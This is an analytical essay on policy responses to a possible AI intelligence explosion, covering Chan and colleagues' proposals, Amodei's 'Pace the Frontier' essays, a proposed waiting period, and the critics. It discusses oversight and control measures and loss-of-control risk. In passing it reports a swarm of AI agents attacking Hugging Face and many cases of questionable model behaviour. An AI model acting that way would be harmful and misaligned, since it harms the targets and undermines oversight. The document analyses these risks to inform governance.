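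A company can put more of its resources into safety. If safety research gets 5 percent of its AI labour, raising the share to 50 percent gives safety research ten times as much labour without any new chips. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and oversight and plans to move more than 100 others, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). But a company that does this on a large scale will fall behind rivals that don't, so this approach also needs a way to slow all companies down.

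### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues' paper is the most prominent statement of this plan. Its 22 authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They describe the self-improvement loop as a workforce of AI researchers that keeps enlarging itself.

That workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An agent generates about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so that compute could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models.

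They also calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

This result is sensitive to λ, and 1.40 is implausibly high if researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. With the λ of 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues used in *GATE*, it would take about four and a half years. However, all of these times would be shorter if the calculation included an initial speed-up from adding millions of AI researchers to a few thousand human ones.

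Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They leave open whether a shortage of chips for experiments, or the length of training runs, would hold back an explosion. They note that past estimates of r come from years when compute was growing quickly, which probably biases them upward, although other errors could bias them downward. They accept that AI's help with research has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are approaching it.

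The first of Chan and colleagues' three priorities for governments is to see how far companies have automated AI research. Companies would report standard figures to governments and outside auditors, including those that Cunningham and colleagues listed among the biggest gaps, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. They would also report any incidents and how they decide to give AI a larger part in research. The number of incidents could be large. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases of questionable behaviour by their models, most of which caused no known harm. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outsiders might test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as nuclear inspectors do at power stations.

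The second priority is to find ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could limit how fast capabilities rise, prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres, or require companies to run automated researchers on isolated networks. Tax incentives and prizes could direct more AI towards safety or neglected diseases. Countries could share incident reports, rehearse a crisis together, and develop ways to check that others are keeping agreements.

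The third is to prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control, better medical defences against AI-designed diseases, and legal limits on how governments use AI. These safeguards can take years to set up, so Chan and colleagues want governments to start before they know whether an explosion is coming.

The list's weakness is that it mostly offers things to "consider" and gives no figure at which a government should act. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that they have no precise definition of an intelligence explosion. A plan that depends on recognising one early will need a definition before it can specify when to act.

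### Pacing the frontier

AI company employees had already asked for some of these tools. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down now. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026).

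Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

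Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first, a commitment OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match. Elon Musk also supported the essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, but that research was unlikely to slow. Withholding capabilities might reduce misuse but would not slow the self-improvement loop.

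In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. During that time it could still use the model for some safety and alignment work, which would give safety research a head start.

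In Ord's terms, the rule would set a minimum generation time. If each round of improvement doubled algorithmic efficiency and the wait were the only delay, a 90-day wait would allow four rounds a year and a 16-fold gain, and a 60-day wait would allow six rounds and a 64-fold gain. Efficiency ordinarily grows about threefold a year, so a year under the rule could still bring roughly two and a half years of algorithmic progress with the 90-day wait, or four with the 60-day wait. The rule would therefore do more to stop a runaway than to preserve today's pace. It could fail to stop a runaway if each round brought a much larger gain, or if most of the improvement came from better tools around an old model.

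Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI similarly objects in Common Dreams that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right about the waiting period, but the fifth principle would let an agency stop the training or use of models that did not meet safety standards.

A waiting period is at least easier to enforce than a ban on recursive self-improvement because, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use the term broadly and others strictly. A ban based on the broad definition would outlaw methods that developers have used for years. A company could avoid a ban based on the strict definition by having one person approve each step.

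### What companies and governments have actually done

The table shows how far these ideas had got by the start of December 2026.

| Idea | What has happened | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | METR staff work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has announced a first group of four organisations | A legal duty to admit them |
| Waiting period for new models | Anthropic has begun a 14-day trial | 60 to 90 days for every leading company |
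| Slower training | Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | A limit that binds competitors too |
| Reports on automated AI research | Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures voluntarily | Standard figures that a law requires |
| Cooperation with China | The two governments have agreed to a channel for reporting incidents | Shared limits, and a way to verify them |

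Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). The difference between their access and an employee's may matter. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company gives evaluators everything it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

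The training delay is real, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Neither company had promised to stop, but the current pace is not a slowdown.

Reporting rules are further behind. Chan and colleagues say that existing rules, such as the California and New York laws on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, either fail to cover AI research inside companies properly or don't specify which figures to report. A company could therefore follow the rules without revealing how fast AI was speeding up its work. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his, but the Associated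 Press reported that it is voluntary.

The American government has shown that it can restrict who uses a finished AI model. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. To slow the self-improvement loop, a government would need similar powers over what companies do with models they haven't released.

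Congress may be more willing to act once Democrats take control in January 2027, but Punto Informatico points out that President Trump could veto a bill.

### Who benefits from the warning?

The companies warning about an intelligence explosion also gain if investors believe they are about to start one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it one of the promises of the AI boom and notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sold shares in November. He also doubts the technical case, partly because so much recent progress is on tasks whose results can be checked, and he compares a closed self-improvement loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and produces only a howl.

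The comparison doesn't fit AI that runs experiments, because their results add information from outside the loop. Salvaggio has a stronger point when he cites Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which did not change course when their studies were going badly. The financial motive is also real, but it predicts Anthropic's behaviour poorly. In August, when a dramatic number might have impressed investors, Anthropic's public report made the acceleration sound smaller than the company had privately estimated. Chan and colleagues mostly work at universities or policy institutes, not AI companies.

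Other critics suspect that the companies want rules that protect them. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), the blogger manton remarks that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, expects the largest developers to write the rules aimed at them and then use those rules to keep others out. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear instead that companies will carry on dangerously with official approval.

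Anthropic's record in Washington gives them some reason for suspicion. In posts that Common Dreams quotes, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. In his essay, Amodei asks for almost the reverse, with federal law as a minimum that states may exceed. Bullock suggests an easy test, which is to write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

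People can object that focusing on an intelligence explosion diverts attention from present harms without questioning anyone's motives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and would rather make institutions more resilient than restrict who may build powerful models, partly because such restrictions concentrate power. On this view, work on an explosion takes lawmakers' time away from fraud, discrimination and jobs.

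Some measures, such as incident reports, better security and outside testing, serve both purposes and would be useful even if AI progress slowed tomorrow. But a 90-day wait before a model may help train its successor would do nothing for someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm, so lawmakers still have to choose how much time to give each problem. Slow adoption of AI wouldn't prevent a takeoff inside an AI company.

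Concern about the abuse of power is a reason both for and against government control of AI. Le Pogam complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Chan and colleagues partly agree, warning that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. But they think an unchecked intelligence explosion could give one company or state more power than any court or rival could restrain. Publishing the criteria for decisions and letting companies appeal them would reduce the danger from officials, although appeals take time.

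### What slowing down would cost

A slower pace would delay any cures or other benefits that AI brings. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the outcome. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years unless a catastrophe at the start destroyed them all. A one-year delay gives up 2 percent of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold is about a quarter of a point. The threshold is lower for people who expect the benefits to last for centuries and higher for those who care most about patients alive today. Nobody knows how much a delay would reduce the risk, and the reduction could be close to zero if companies wasted the time.

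It could also be close to zero if only one company slowed down. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI leaders that the pace might have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic waits while its rivals continue, the most advanced AI may arrive only slightly later, and from a less careful company.

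Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that the United States has a larger lead than Amodei allows, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. The answer would show whether Amodei opposes a pause only because he worries about China, or also because he believes companies can build the technology safely.

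A pause that covered only training could make a later takeoff sharper, because the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing. After a year of growth at the current rate, the same AI could run on more than three times as many chips. To avoid this, governments would have to limit the growth of computing power too, or use the year to build controls that would still work when training resumed.
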